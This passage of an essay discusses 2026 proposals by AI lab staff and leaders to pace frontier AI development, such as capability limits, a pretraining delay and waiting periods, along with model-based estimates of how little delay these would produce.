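Some of the people building AI have begun to test the claim that nobody can slow it down. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They warned that AI might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to control it, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Because no tools yet existed for pacing the automation of AI research, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

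On 30 November 2026 two companies went further. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits.

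On the same day, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

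Neither company wants to give up AI, and Amodei describes a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". But he does not share Mechanize's view of choice. He writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make them very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

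The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used its model of AI progress to estimate what the measures would achieve (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
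| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland); 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| A 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) |

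A six-week delay gains two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low and describes the other figures as very uncertain.

These results come from a single model, and from people who want a much longer pause, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The reasoning is sound, though, and seems to support Mechanize, since one company's restraint hardly changes the date. But the model only estimates the effect of small measures. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so this would probably require an international agreement.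 Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock find that the waiting periods would cause a shorter delay than that.

A fair test of "whatever we do" would require governments and companies to agree on a strict limit, find a way to verify compliance, and keep to the limit for several years. Judging by earlier cases of restraint, the small number of frontier AI producers would help, while dangerous rivals and large immediate profits would make restraint harder. If a serious agreement failed, that would be evidence for Barnett and colleagues' claim. If it held for ten years, it would refute their claim for those ten years but have no bearing on Bostrom's conjecture.
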